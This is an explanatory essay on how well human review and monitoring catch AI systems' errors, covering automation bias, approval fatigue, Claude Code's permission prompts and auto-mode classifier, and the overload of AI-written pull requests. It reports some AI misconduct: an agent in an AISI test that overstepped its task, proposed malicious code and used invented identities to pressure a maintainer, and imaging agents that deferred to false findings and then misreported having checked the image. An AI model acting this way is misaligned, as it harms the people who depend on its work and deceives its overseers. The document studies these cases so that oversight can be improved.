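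Even with complete data on outcomes, people can disagree about what counts as an error. *Towards Auditing AI Systems in the Wild* (Vadlamani, Srinivasan and Parthasarathy, 2026) describes the dispute over COMPAS, a tool that US courts have used to predict reoffending. The news organisation ProPublica objected that the tool's false positive rate differed by race. The developer used the same data to reply that the tool met another standard of fairness, calibration across groups.

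### What proxies can establish

Organisations often monitor proxies while they wait for outcomes. These are quicker signals that may move with the error rate. *Evidence Sufficiency Under Delayed Ground Truth* (Solozobov, 2026) tested some of them on about 590,000 transactions from a fraud data set, introducing artificial changes and withholding the true outcomes for 30 to 180 days. The proxies detected every change that altered the inputs, but none that left the inputs looking the same and changed only which transactions were fraudulent.

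A better proxy of the same kind wouldn't have helped, because if the inputs look the same and the model treats them the same way, the change doesn't show up in the model's data. Fraudsters have a strong incentive to create this situation, and the app that fakes broken lamps would create it.

Another approach estimates errors from the model's own confidence. If a model reports 90 percent confidence in each of 1,000 decisions, about 100 are probably wrong. This works only while the reported confidence matches the model's actual accuracy. Solozobov notes that concept shift makes the two diverge, usually making the model look better than it is. Guan and colleagues describe a nine-year study of kidney injury models that continued to rank patients well while their predicted probabilities became less accurate.

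Proxies are more useful when combined with some true answers. *Prediction-Powered Risk Monitoring of Deployed Models for Detecting Harmful Distribution Shifts* (Zhang, Cai and colleagues, 2026) proposes having another AI model judge many cases, then using a few correctly labelled ones to measure the judge's bias and subtract it. The retailer could have an AI judge 1,500 decisions a day and use the auditor's 100 to correct the result.

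Zhang and colleagues tested this on a language model that began to receive harder questions. The model's average error passed the permitted level at step 280. The combined method, which used one true answer and 15 AI judgements at each step, raised the alarm at about step 500, compared with step 530 for true answers alone. In a test on images, the combined method raised the alarm about 160 steps after the error passed the permitted level, while a monitor with no true answers never raised it during the trial.

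The gain is modest, about 30 steps out of a delay of 250. A stronger judge shortened the delay further. The experiments generally allowed a false-alarm risk of up to 25 percent, and a stricter limit would delay the alarms.

### Releasing changes on offline tests alone

An offline test runs a new version of an AI system on stored cases before any customer uses it. Companies that release the new version because it did well in this test are relying on a proxy for what will happen to real users. An A/B test measures what happens to real users by giving the new version to a random share of them and comparing the results, but it is slower.

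*When Can You Ship on Evals Alone?* (Schultzberg, October 2026), a Spotify study, works out when a company could skip the A/B test. The company first collects past changes for which it has both offline and A/B results, and estimates how well the offline results predict the A/B results. It then calculates the probability that a new change won't benefit users. It releases the change if that probability is at most 10 percent, drops it if the probability of a benefit is at most 10 percent, and runs an A/B test otherwise.

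Schultzberg's main example is an invented customer support agent. The company releases changes that raise the offline score by at least 2.94 percentage points and drops those that lower it by 3.02 points or more. These two rules let it decide on about 20 percent of changes without an A/B test.

Once the rule is in use, the company no longer learns how the changes it releases without an A/B test affect users. Schultzberg simulated a failure of the rule, with 150 proposed changes in each period. From the seventh period on, large gains in the true offline effect stopped bringing matching benefits to users, as might happen if developers had learned to optimize for the test. The offline scores looked the same as before, and the company went on releasing about 19 changes a period without an A/B test. Of these, 31 percent brought users no benefit or did harm, three times the promised limit.

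As a remedy, the company A/B tested a random 40 percent of the changes it would otherwise have released without an A/B test. An anytime-valid detector using these tests found the problem in 96 percent of runs, a median of 3.5 periods after it began. The company then went back to A/B testing every change, which cut the number of bad releases after the problem began from 59 per run to 23.

Monitors that used only data the company already had missed the problem almost every time. A monitor on the offline scores couldn't detect it because the distribution of those scores hadn't changed. A monitor on the results of ordinary A/B tests detected it in only 1.7 percent of runs, because those tests covered changes with middling scores, where the problem barely showed.

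The 96 percent figure comes from a simulation with many releases and a severe break. At 19 releases a period, a 40 percent audit gives about eight results per period, and about 27 in total by the median time of detection. A company that releases two such changes a month would need more than a year to collect 27 results, even if it audited every change.

Schultzberg also tried the method on real data, 183 headline changes from the news site Upworthy. An AI judge scored how informative each headline was, and the outcome was how many readers clicked. The scores predicted clicks so poorly that a new headline would have had to score 134 points higher than the old one, on a 100-point scale, to skip the A/B test. The rule therefore sent every change to a test, as it should when the proxy is poor.

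The retailer's audit sample has to be random for the same reason. If the auditor checked only refunds on which the agent had low confidence, she would miss a new kind of fraud that the agent approves with high confidence.

### How many organisations monitor

Only 9 percent of AI healthcare tools registered with the FDA, the US medical regulator, included a plan for surveillance after release, according to a review cited in *Statistically Valid Post-Deployment Monitoring Should Be Standard for AI-Based Digital Health* (Dolin, Li and colleagues, 2025). The paper describes current monitoring as manual, sporadic and reactive.

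Dolin and colleagues propose formal tests with stated error rates. Some would look for changes in the patients or in the link between their data and their diagnoses. Others would test whether the tool's performance had fallen by more than a preset amount, such as two percentage points of accuracy. A hospital would then look for the groups of patients most affected. Dolin and colleagues acknowledge that the main practical difficulty remains unsolved, because testing performance requires true diagnoses, which are often late, expensive or missing. Their proposal also doesn't cover large language models.

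The 9 percent figure concerns what manufacturers reported, so hospitals may be monitoring more than it suggests. Luis and colleagues found only a few published accounts of working programmes in radiology, including ones at the Mayo Clinic and Stanford. They write that monitoring elsewhere often depends on informal feedback, occasional audits and incident reports.

In their study, the platform kept raw monitoring data for only 30 days, and the researchers extracted the data from one of the two trusts after that period had ended, so they could not report on that trust's inputs or the software's outputs there. A hospital that learns of a missed cancer a year later will need the software's reading of the original scan, so it has to keep its records for at least as long as it can take to learn the true diagnosis.

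## How often do people catch an AI system's mistakes?

Most of the cost calculations for human review are based on a reviewer who catches 90 percent of the agent's errors. In experiments, people have reached the right answer despite wrong AI advice between 20 and 92 percent of the time, depending on their experience, the kind of mistake and what else they could see.

### Two kinds of error

Automation bias leads to errors of commission, in which a person acts on wrong advice, and errors of omission, in which a person misses a problem because the system didn't flag it. The retailer's reviewer makes an error of commission if she approves a $400 refund for a coffee machine because the agent recommends it, even though the order record shows the customer has already had a refund. She makes an error of omission if she doesn't look closely at a doctored photograph because the agent, which usually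 warns her about them, didn't flag it.

*Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of AI's effects on clinical reasoning, traces the idea that people over-rely on automation to research on aviation. Researchers later found the same bias in doctors using decision-support software. In 2010, Parasuraman and Manzey reviewed studies from aviation, medicine and the military. According to a summary in *When Helpfulness Overrides Causal Caution* (2026), they attributed this over-reliance to how people divide their attention. On this view, a reviewer with several things to watch may stop checking a tool that is nearly always right because the others seem to need more attention, not necessarily because she is lazy.

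In 1983 the psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge argued that automation takes away the practice its supervisors need, which she called an irony of automation. Mitchell and colleagues explain that the more a system can do, the more its operator's skills and awareness of the situation fade, so she is least prepared when she most needs to step in. For example, an employee who used to decide 160 refunds a day knew what a genuine photograph of a broken lamp looked like, but a successor who sees only the cases the AI agent escalates may never learn this.

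Mitchell and colleagues think the same is happening with AI agents, though they say the evidence is still emerging. Experts are vulnerable too, especially just outside their own field, as when an experienced programmer uses an agent to write code in an unfamiliar language.

### Experiments with wrong advice

In *Automation Bias in Mammography* (2023), Dratsch, Chen and colleagues had 27 radiologists read 50 mammograms. Each image came with a suggested BI-RADS category, a standard grade for how suspicious a mammogram looks. The radiologists believed the suggestions came from a new AI product, but the researchers had simulated it. They made the first ten suggestions correct to establish the product's credibility, then made 12 of the next 40 wrong.

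| Radiologists | Correct when the suggestion was right | Correct when the suggestion was wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Inexperienced | 79.7% | 19.8% |
| Moderately experienced | 81.3% | 24.8% |
| Very experienced | 82.3% | 45.5% |

The middle column shows how the radiologists did with correct advice, which is probably better than they would have done alone. So part of each drop comes from losing that help, and the rest from being misled by the wrong suggestion. Still, even the very experienced radiologists got more than half of the mammograms with wrong suggestions wrong.

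Experience protected readers more in a smaller experiment, *Automation bias in AI-assisted detection of cerebral aneurysms on time-of-flight MR angiography*. Nine readers examined 20 brain scans with and without AI. When the AI raised a false alert, inexperienced readers rated 63 percent of the scans unremarkable without AI but only 23 percent with it. Very experienced readers rated 63 percent unremarkable both times. Each percentage comes from just 30 ratings. Experts may find it easier to dismiss a false alert when they can look at the marked blood vessel than when the AI gives a suspicion grade.

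*Large language models improve physician accuracy but lead to false reliance* (Chanda, Wies and colleagues, 2026) tested a working AI system, CORA, with 46 dermatology physicians. Each physician answered 16 questions alone, then saw CORA's answers with links to guidelines, textbooks and case reports. They judged whether each source supported CORA's answer before giving their final answer. The physicians' accuracy rose from 70.8 to 82.6 percent. They corrected 110 of their own wrong answers and changed 23 right ones to wrong.

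In 48 cases, the physician's first answer was right and CORA's was wrong. The physicians kept their own answer in 31 of these cases (65 percent). They kept it in 23 of 25 cases (92 percent) when they thought none of the sources supported CORA's answer, but in only 8 of 23 (35 percent) when they thought at least one did.

Chanda and colleagues didn't assign the supporting citations at random, so the citations may not have caused the whole difference. Wrong answers that seem to have a good source may be more plausible even without the citation. Removing the citations could also lead physicians to correct fewer of their own mistakes. When the physician was wrong and CORA was right, physicians switched to the right answer 77 percent of the time if they saw a supporting source and 34 percent if they didn't.

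The largest of these experiments, reported in *Bias in the Loop* (Beck, Eckman and colleagues, 2025), involved 2,784 people recruited online, most of whom had no special knowledge of the task. Each person saw ten tables from company reports, each with a figure for greenhouse gas emissions "according to the AI", and was asked whether the figure was correct. People caught 82 percent of planted errors such as two swapped digits, and 77 percent of those where the figure came from the wrong row or column. They caught only 31 percent of errors that required them to apply a rule, such as that a figure must cover the whole company, even though the rules were at the bottom of every screen.

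Suppose half of the wrong $400 refunds contained a simple mismatch and the other half broke a policy that takes some thought to apply. If the retailer's reviewer did as well as these volunteers, she would catch about 57 percent of the errors, well below the 80 percent needed to break even. The review would cost $1.60 per refund and save $1.13. A program could check for the mismatches at almost no cost, but she would still have to review for the policy errors, which she is worse at catching.

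### Why some studies find much less bias

In *Stuck on Suggestions*, Rosbach, Ammeling and colleagues (2026) found automation bias, where wrong AI advice overturns a correct answer the expert had given alone, in only about 7 percent of cases. They asked 28 pathology experts to estimate the share of tumour cells in 20 microscope images, first alone and then, two weeks later, with an AI estimate. Earlier medical studies had reported rates of 6 to 11 percent. As in the study of CORA, the AI improved accuracy overall.

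These percentages look much smaller than the mammography results, largely because they have a different denominator. The physicians using CORA gave up a right answer in 17 of the 48 cases where CORA contradicted it with a wrong one. That is 35 percent of those cases, but 2.3 percent of all 736 decisions. A hospital deciding whether to use an AI system needs the rate across all decisions and the number of mistakes the AI corrects. Someone designing a gate needs to know what share of the AI's errors people catch, because a low rate across all decisions may simply mean that the AI is seldom wrong.

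The pathologists also didn't just copy the AI. Researchers often measure how far people move towards advice with this formula:

weight of advice = (final answer − first answer) ÷ (advice − first answer).

If a pathologist first estimates 40 percent, the AI says 60 and the pathologist then answers 50, the AI's advice has a weight of 0.5. Rosbach and colleagues used a related statistical model and found that the experts' first estimates had slightly more influence than the AI's. Moving halfway is reasonable if the advice is independent and about as good as the person's own estimate. People typically move only about 30 percent of the way towards outside advice, so some influence from an AI system may be an improvement.

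Some experts give AI advice too little weight. *Third annual transplant AI symposium* reports a talk by Pranav Rajpurkar of Harvard Medical School about an experiment with 227 radiologists reading chest X-rays. The AI outperformed 78 percent of them on one standard measure, yet giving them its advice did not improve their performance on average. Rajpurkar's team attributed this to "automation neglect". At a gate, such neglect adds false alarms because reviewers overrule correct decisions.

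Averages can hide opposite effects on different people. *Source-Dependent Deference in Medical Imaging Agents Under Falsified Findings* (Roy, Rashid and Mia, 2026) cites an older study of software that marks suspicious areas on mammograms. The software raised the share of cancers found by 1.6 percentage points among the weakest readers and lowered it by 14.5 points among the six best. Expertise did not protect against this drop, perhaps because the best readers started with the most correct answers and so could lose the most.

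In another experiment that Roy and colleagues describe, wrong advice reduced clinicians' accuracy by about the same amount whether it was labelled as coming from an AI system or from a human expert. Some of what researchers call automation bias may therefore be ordinary deference to advice, and a reviewer who checks a colleague's proposals may have the same problem.

### A review that worked

In July 2026 a human reviewer stopped an AI agent from adding malicious code to a public software project. The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body, was testing what advanced models could do with open internet access and some safety filters switched off. According to AISI's *Incident Report* (2026), one agent went beyond its task and proposed the code to the project's maintainer, the person who decides which changes to accept. The agent also invented online identities to press him to approve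 the code, but he refused.

A member of the public had noticed the code and warned the maintainer. SC Media's *Student thwarted real-world supply chain attack by rogue Mythos 5 agent* (2026) reports that this outsider began to doubt himself when two accounts controlled by the agent argued with him. He then ran the code in an isolated environment, used an AI model to help evaluate it, and confirmed that it was malicious.

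Unlike the refund reviewer, he could test the code instead of weighing one person's word against another's, and he had no other cases waiting. The project also lost little by rejecting a stranger's change, whereas the retailer has to pay most of its customers. AISI adds that in several cases the margin between failure and success was narrow and depended on human vigilance, and that no technical barrier would reliably stop a more capable agent.

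### What makes a mistake easier to catch

Errors were far more common in these experiments than at a typical gate. In the mammography experiment, 30 percent of the later suggestions were wrong, and in Beck and colleagues' experiment, four of the last seven were. The retailer's reviewer sees about one wrong payment in every 200 refunds of $300 to $500, so she would be right 99.5 percent of the time if she approved everything without looking.

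In *Reader bias in breast cancer screening related to cancer prevalence*, Al-Bazzaz, Janicijevic and Strand (2024) studied how a high rate of cancer affects radiologists. Half of the mammograms they used came from women with cancer, a far higher share than in ordinary screening. Radiologists who know that half the images show cancer have good reason to look hard at each one. Experiments with many errors may therefore overstate how often people catch mistakes in everyday work, even before attention declines over many cases.

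A short run of good or bad advice may have little effect on how well people judge later advice. Beck and colleagues made the first three AI suggestions all correct for some participants and all wrong for others, and found no difference in how well the two groups judged the next seven. But three suggestions are a much shorter run than the 199 correct refunds that may come between mistakes.

Mistakes are also harder to catch when the work takes more effort to check. *From Delegation to Action Approval* (2026) cites research in which developers found unfamiliar code from AI agents hard to review and sometimes treated passing tests as evidence that it was correct. In another study it cites, people with an AI assistant wrote less secure code than people without one but were more likely to believe it was secure. Agents also ask for permission to run commands or install software, and even a careful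 code review can miss the effects because they may never appear in the finished code.

Time pressure made the pathologists rely more on the AI. It made the estimates resulting from automation bias less accurate, but it didn't make the bias more frequent.

The retailer can make checking easier by showing the reviewer the delivery date from the order system beside the date the agent used.

Explanations help people catch mistakes if they make the AI's answer easier to check. *Trusting the Tool* (2026) summarises research in which explanations sometimes increased over-reliance, but reduced it when checking the AI's output was easy compared with doing the task alone. *AI Consilium* (Bokov, Panin et al., 2026) describes a randomised experiment in which biased AI advice made clinicians less accurate, even when it came with visual explanations. It also cites a study in which AI-written explanations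 made physicians more likely to agree with a diagnosis, although the explanations contained significant errors.

AWS advises showing reviewers the agent's reasoning and supporting data, but fluent reasoning may only make a wrong decision more convincing. The original record gives reviewers something to check the decision against.

### Should the person or the AI judge first?

A reviewer who decides before seeing the AI's answer can't anchor on it, that is, give it too much weight because it came first. *Trusting the Tool* lists deciding first among the methods that reduce over-reliance.

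*Who Goes First?* (2022) compared radiologists who saw an AI's findings on X-rays from the start with radiologists who recorded a provisional diagnosis first. The first group agreed with the AI more often, including when it was wrong. The second group rarely changed their diagnosis when the AI disagreed. This protected them from its mistakes, but they also made little use of its correct advice, even though the AI was more accurate than they were.

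*From tool to teammate in a randomized controlled trial* (Everett and colleagues, 2026) reports a randomised comparison of the two orders with 70 doctors, most of them specialists in internal medicine. The doctors took part in late 2024 and early 2025, using a customised version of GPT-4, now an old model. Each had an hour to work through up to six written cases. One group saw the AI's diagnoses first, while the other gave its own diagnoses before consulting the AI. Both groups could then see a comparison of the two opinions.

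Doctors scored 85 percent when the AI went first and 82 percent when it went second, compared with 75 percent without AI. The three-point gap was not statistically significant, but the trial was too small to detect a gap of less than about ten points. The AI-first group scored significantly higher, by about 9 percent, on the final diagnosis and next steps, which would affect a patient most. When the AI gave a second opinion, scores on those parts rose in 36 percent of cases and fell in 8 percent.

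These results do not show that AI-first is the better order for a gate. The AI alone scored 87 percent, so doctors who followed it were usually right, and the trial measured their average accuracy, not how many of the AI's errors they caught. If a retailer's agent is right 99.5 percent of the time, a reviewer who copies every decision will also be right 99.5 percent of the time, but will catch none of the agent's errors.

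When the AI went second in the trial, the doctors pasted their own answers into the system along with the case, and the AI tended to repeat them despite instructions to disregard them. In a sample of 29 cases from each group, the AI's list included all three of the doctor's diagnoses in 48 percent of cases when the AI went second and 3 percent when it went first. *What's the Difference?* (2026) describes the danger of such agreement, citing a pathology study in which AI advice reinforced an expert's mistaken estimate by matching it.

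It is probably best for the reviewer and the agent to decide without seeing each other's answers. This is easy with refunds, because the software can hide the agent's decision until the reviewer records hers. People who decide first rarely change their minds, so a second employee should settle disagreements.

If deciding first lengthens a review from three minutes to four, each review costs $2.00. On the $400 refunds, a reviewer who caught every error would save only $2.00 per refund, which leaves nothing to cover false alarms. On a $900 television with the same error rate, catching 90 percent of errors would save $4.05, enough to pay for the extra minute.

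### Do the usual remedies work?

Training is the most common suggestion, but the evidence here gives little support for brief training. Beck and colleagues' participants completed a tutorial and two worked examples, one containing an error, and still missed most of the errors that required a rule. People who spent longer on the tutorial were no more accurate. Years of professional practice seem to help more. The more experienced pathologists relied less on the AI, as did those who were more confident in their unaided estimates.

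A warning that the AI can be wrong is easy to give but probably not enough. Everett and colleagues reminded all the doctors that the system could make errors and encouraged them to challenge it, yet some gave worse answers after consulting it. Because every doctor received the reminder, the trial can't show whether it prevented other mistakes.

Offering a bonus made no clear difference in Beck and colleagues' experiment, where half the participants could win £0.75 for being among the most accurate 10 percent. A larger bonus might have worked. Dratsch told RSNA News that making people feel accountable for their own decisions can reduce automation bias, but his experiment didn't test this.

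People can miss more errors when rejecting a suggestion takes more work. Beck and colleagues required some participants to supply the right figure whenever they marked one as wrong, and these participants let more errors through. They also rejected fewer correct figures, so their overall accuracy didn't suffer, but at a gate a missed error usually does much more harm than a false alarm. If the retailer asks for a written reason only when the reviewer rejects a refund, approval becomes the easier option. Asking her to record the deciding fact whether she approves or rejects would remove that incentive.

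Choosing reviewers who are sceptical of AI may help. In the same experiment, people with a less favourable view of AI caught more errors and were more accurate overall, although they also rejected more correct figures. The researchers measured these attitudes in a survey a week earlier and didn't change them, so the result doesn't show that teaching employees to distrust AI would have the same effect.

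Mitchell and colleagues recommend pauses at important points, interfaces that help people catch up on what the agent is doing, rotation between tasks, and work that maintains people's skills. The last recommendation addresses Bainbridge's concern most directly, and one way to follow it is to reserve some decisions for people, as Reid and colleagues suggest. Mitchell and colleagues' proposals draw on decades of automation research, but their effect on how often people catch AI agents' mistakes is still uncertain.

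Replacing the human reviewer with another AI system doesn't remove the problem. Roy and colleagues let AI agents answer questions about medical images, then gave them a false finding. The strongest of the four models abandoned a correct answer in 1 of 13 cases when the finding came from a software tool, and in 10 of 13 when the message attributed it to a radiologist. The two messages also differed in format, and the pilot used only 20 images, so the radiologist's authority may not explain the whole difference.

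After accepting a false finding, the agents usually cited the image as evidence in their written reasons and almost never mentioned that it conflicted with the finding. In one case the strongest model first described a patient's diaphragm as normally curved, then reported that the curve was missing, "in agreement with the reviewing radiologist". Anyone who read only the second answer would have thought the model had checked the image and confirmed the finding.

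## What happens to human review when there is too much of it?

A reviewer can also miss a mistake because she has too many cases to check. This approval fatigue has a different cause from automation bias. A reviewer who distrusts the refund agent is less likely to follow its advice blindly, but the number of requests still tires her. She may open every photograph in the morning but, after 150 honest claims, approve refunds without opening the photographs, even though she trusts the agent no more than before.

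A reviewer may approve a long run of cases because she trusts the agent or because she is tired, and the approvals look the same either way. *Let the Agent Do It?* (2026), a study of how software practitioners decide what an AI agent may do, warns that repeated approval may reflect habit, fatigue or a need to keep moving rather than growing trust. A tired reviewer needs fewer cases, and warning her about the agent's faults won't help.

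Hospitals had this problem long before AI agents existed. Bedside monitors sound so many unnecessary alarms that nurses become slower to answer them. Hospital staff call this alarm fatigue. Prescribing software warns doctors about so many minor drug interactions that they override most of the warnings, including some that matter. Turan notes that security analysts who watch for break-ins tire of alerts in the same way.

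### One dangerous command among the routine ones

AI coding agents have given programmers approval fatigue. These agents run commands on the user's computer that can do anything from listing a folder to deleting it. Anthropic designed its coding agent, Claude Code, to ask for permission before running commands, so a user may have to make dozens or hundreds of decisions a day.

Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) reports an experiment on how carefully people review permission prompts. The company hired 1,053 professional testers through a research vendor for a coding study. They worked in a test environment and knew they were being evaluated, but not on what. Partway through each session, the researchers replaced the text of one permission prompt with a clearly dangerous command, and the vendor recorded whether the tester approved it. Approving it did no damage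 because only the text had changed.

Anthropic also gave the commands to auto mode, in which an AI classifier approves or blocks the agent's actions. The table compares the two. Some cells are calculated from the published totals.

| | Classifier blocked it | Classifier allowed it | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tester refused it | 137 | 6 | 143 |
| Tester approved it | 800 | 110 | 910 |
| Total | 937 | 116 | 1,053 |

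The testers stopped 13.6 percent of the dangerous commands and the classifier stopped 89 percent. Using both checks would have stopped 943 commands, only six more than the classifier alone. At their overall rate, the testers would have stopped about 16 of the 116 commands the classifier missed, rather than six, so those commands were probably harder for people to spot too.

Testers caught about 17 percent of the dangerous commands that came early in a session, but only about 5 percent of those that came after 50 or more prompts. The classifier's catch rate stayed flat. Anthropic doesn't say whether it chose the position of the dangerous prompt at random, so the people who got through 50 prompts may have been hastier from the start. The decline fits approval fatigue, but fatigue can't explain most of the misses, because testers approved about 83 percent of the dangerous commands even early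 on. They may have already had the habit of clicking "approve" from their own work, or they may not have understood the commands.

### How far the result applies to real work

Anthropic sells Claude Code and published these figures to explain why it was making auto mode the default, so it had an interest in a low human score. The testers were also not working on their own code, and a developer who could lose a month's work might read the prompt more carefully. But people who know they are being evaluated tend to take more care than usual. Even if developers at work caught four times as many dangerous commands as the testers did, they would still miss nearly half.

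In real use, people approve 97 percent of Claude Code's permission prompts. Anthropic suggests that many users approve prompts by reflex, but it also says that most prompts are probably for safe, routine commands. If so, a careful user would approve nearly all of them too. Similarly, a perfect reviewer of the retailer's $300 to $500 refunds would approve 99.5 percent.

The same users reject 39 percent of the plans that Claude presents for approval, which matters for deciding when to ask them. They are clearly willing to say no, but they may reject a plan because they prefer another approach, so the figure doesn't show that people are better at spotting danger in plans.

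Anthropic also examined real sessions from May and June 2026 that its safety systems had flagged, and had a model grade the harm in each. Of the sessions with manual approval, 6.3 percent contained a seriously damaging action that the user hadn't explicitly asked for, such as deleting rows from a live database. In auto mode the share was 2.4 percent.

That comparison is weaker than the experiment because users chose their own mode. *Running auto mode in production* (Vorwerck, 2026), a set of Anthropic customer stories, describes a cloud engineer at the software company Gusto who switches out of auto mode and checks each action by hand when he works on production infrastructure, the live systems that customers depend on. If many users do this, manual sessions will include more of the dangerous work and could contain more accidents even if people review them well.

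### How users escape the prompts

By June 2026, 49.5 percent of active users of Claude Code's command-line version had written a rule that lets some commands run without a prompt for approval. Five percent allowed every command. Another 43 percent allowed anything that runs through a general-purpose tool such as Python, which is nearly as broad because a Python program can delete files as easily as a direct command. The share of users with such rules was growing by about one percentage point a week.

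Users can also turn the prompts off. A quarter of interactive sessions started in a mode that skips them entirely, and 62 percent of users had at some point used that mode or clicked "don't ask again" for commands.

*Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) links such shortcuts to actual problems. User review contributed to the problem in 105 of the 290 reports it examined about agents and users' files. In 80 of these, the user had set the agent to run without asking, often because the alternative was hundreds of prompts a session. In 31, the user had approved a prompt that didn't show what the command would do. For example, "python3 setup.py" looks routine, but approving it runs whatever code the file contains.

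A gate that requires approval too often can therefore lead to less checking than one that rarely requires it. The retailer would have the same problem if its reviewer approved all 40 waiting refunds with one click at five o'clock.

### The queue for AI-written code

The code that an agent writes also needs review. On GitHub, which hosts many open-source projects, contributors propose changes in pull requests, which maintainers review before merging. GitHub's *Welcome to the Eternal September of open source* (2026) points out that contributions have become easier to create but not to review. Removing prompts can lengthen the review queue. Anthropic reports that its Team and Enterprise customers who use auto mode ship about 25 percent more pull requests, although those teams may have been busier to begin with.

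Lamb (2026), in *Reviewing the AI PR Deluge, Late 2026*, describes the effect on Apache DataFusion, an open-source query engine he helps maintain. The project had about 300 open pull requests in the summer and 500 by mid-October, and the number was still rising in December. One account opened 12 pull requests in under three hours. Lamb increasingly sees maintainers approve a change seemingly because a coding agent has approved it. In *My plan for reviewing PRs in Open Source Projects* (2026), he adds that his review comments often receive what look like unedited AI replies within minutes, so the exchange takes him far more effort than it takes the contributor.

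Other projects have closed channels to outsiders. In January 2026, the maintainers of cURL, a widely used program for transferring data, stopped paying for reports of security flaws after six years of doing so. *AI Slop is DDoSing Open Source* (Afroz, Miller and colleagues, 2026) says that AI-generated reports had cut the valid share from about one in six to one in 20 or 30. It also estimates that, across 294 projects, the merge rate for one-time contributors' pull requests in 2025 was 18 percent lower than expected. Some of the rejected contributors would have become maintainers, so a project that protects its reviewers this way may have fewer reviewers later.

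Companies have the same trouble. *Level Up! AI-Driven Challenges and Adaptations to Code Review Practices* (Newman, Bird and colleagues, 2026) reports a July and August survey of 2,590 developers at a large software company. Since AI-assisted coding began, 56 percent had found it harder to keep up with the volume of reviews, and 22 percent had found it easier. Forty-seven percent said reviews now fell short of what they wanted more often, and 19 percent said less often. One developer said of colleagues, "they want an approval, they don't want a review". Only about 9 percent of those invited took part, and developers with a grievance may have been more likely to answer.

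*AI coding agents are reviewing their own code* (Kerner, 2026) reports on a smaller survey of 377 engineers and managers, in which 45 percent named review capacity as the biggest bottleneck in delivering software. A vendor of AI code review sponsored the survey.

It is harder to tell whether reviewers have become careless. *Habituation at the Gate* (Yu, Jia and colleagues, 2026) covers 11,429 reviews by 400 people who repeatedly reviewed pull requests from AI agents in 2025. With each person's reviews divided into ten stages, the approval rate rose from 27.9 percent in the first stage to 42.4 percent in the last. Comments on specific lines of code fell by 22 percent. The median wait for a review rose from 3.9 hours in the first half of a person's reviews to 13.5 in the second, perhaps because of a growing backlog.

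The pull requests didn't get smaller, and approval of human-written ones in the same projects fell over the period. Yu and colleagues think habit under a growing workload explains this better than well-founded trust, mainly because the reviewers who approved more also commented less. But better code would produce the same pattern, since a reviewer who finds nothing wrong has little to comment on. The developers of all four main agents updated them during 2025, and the researchers acknowledge that they had no measure of code quality.

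### Letting a program check first

Auto mode is one way to send people fewer requests for approval. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* describes a classifier that checks actions in two passes. Edits inside the project folder and actions that only read files go ahead without a check. For most other actions, a quick first pass errs on the side of blocking, and a slower second pass reconsiders what the first flagged. The second pass cut the share of ordinary actions wrongly blocked from 8.5 to 0.4 percent. But on 52 real cases in which the agent had gone beyond its instructions, it raised the share missed from 6.6 to 17 percent.

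The classifier receives the user's messages and the agent's commands but not the agent's explanations, so a persuasive excuse can't affect its decision. In most of the misses Anthropic examined, the classifier detected the danger but wrongly treated the action as one the user had consented to. For instance, a user who asks the agent to "clean up" a pull request hasn't agreed to let it overwrite the project's history. After three blocks in a row, or 20 in a session, Claude Code goes back to prompting the user.

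The programmer Willison (2026) accepts that Anthropic's auto mode is better than constant prompts, but notes that it still let through 11 percent of the dangerous commands. He also wants more independent confirmation of Anthropic's claims about prompt injection, in which an attacker hides instructions in material the agent reads. He doubts that any classifier could stop an agent from following a software package's normal-looking setup instructions if one step secretly installs a program that steals data.

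Anthropic still advises people to review high-stakes changes to production infrastructure themselves, even though its testers caught 13.6 percent of dangerous commands. An engineer who checks a few commands he has judged risky, on a system he knows, is in a much better position than a tester who has already answered fifty prompts. The experiment didn't measure how well such an engineer does.

The evidence for an automated first check in code review is mixed. Newman and colleagues asked developers which changes to the review process had helped most. The most popular answer, chosen by 27 percent, was expecting authors to check their own pull requests, by hand or with AI, before submitting them. But developers who used AI to review code reported slightly more difficulty keeping up, perhaps because they turned to AI when they already had long queues.

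Faster review can also attract more submissions. Tunc (2026), in *Does the AI Reviewer Alleviate or Aggravate the Maintenance Burden?*, used GitHub's introduction of an AI reviewer in 2025 as a natural experiment. Maintainers got through human-written pull requests faster, but submissions rose sharply at first and bot submissions stayed higher, so the total burden grew.

The retailer's customers can't see how quickly its reviewers work, so the retailer could gain more from screening refunds before review. Suppose a program screens the 200 daily refunds between $300 and $500, one of which is wrong on average. It flags 90 percent of the wrong refunds and 10 percent of the correct ones, and only flagged refunds go to a reviewer.

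| | Reviewer sees every refund | Reviewer sees flagged refunds |
|---|---|---|
| Refunds to review each day | 200 | About 21 |
| Reviewing time | 10 hours | About 1 hour |
| Share of refunds reviewed that are wrong | 1 in 200 | About 1 in 23 |
| Errors caught, if the reviewer stops 90% of those she sees | 90% | 81% |
| Net saving a day | $40 | About $290, less the cost of the program |

The screened gate catches fewer errors in theory, but a reviewer with 21 cases is much more likely to maintain her 90 percent rate than one with 200. The retailer would still need to audit some unflagged refunds, because otherwise no one would review them.

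### Fewer, clearer and better-grouped requests

Fewer approval requests won't be enough if people can't tell what they are approving. According to Vorwerck, Claude works nine times longer between interruptions with auto mode as the default. But the testers caught only 17 percent of dangerous commands even near the start of a session, so reducing the number of requests might only bring users back to that rate.

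*Let the Agent Do It?* suggests that prompts show whether the user could recover from an action, with stronger warnings or a second confirmation for actions that are hard to undo. The refund screen could likewise replace "Approve refund?" with "Second refund on this order", which gives the reviewer a reason to stop. The study also describes how refusing permission can lead to more requests, because agents are designed to look for another way to do the task. One person who had refused several requests could no longer tell whether the agent was respecting the limit. Software would spare the user some of these repeated requests if it applied a refusal to the whole task, not just one command.

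Batching related cases saves reviewers the effort of switching between subjects. In Newman and colleagues' survey, 21 percent of developers were batching more than they used to, but developers ranked it the least helpful of eight ways of managing attention. The differences were small, and the ranking reflects opinion, not measured catch rates. Batching may help more with refunds, because a reviewer who sees 20 lamp claims together can notice that two customers have sent the same photograph. Each claim should still need its own decision, so that reviewers can't approve a whole batch at once.

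### Limits on load

An organisation can limit how many cases reach each reviewer or how many each person may submit. Reid and colleagues recommend limiting the cases per reviewer and tracking warning signs, including the age of the oldest waiting request and the time a reviewer spends on each one. They offer no measurements of how well this works.

DataFusion chose the second kind. Contributors without permission to change the code directly may now have only three pull requests open for review at a time, so they have to choose the ones that matter most. The maintainers also close pull requests faster when authors don't answer comments. The queue has kept growing anyway, partly because the number of first-time contributors each month more than tripled between June and October, and each newcomer can also have three pull requests open.

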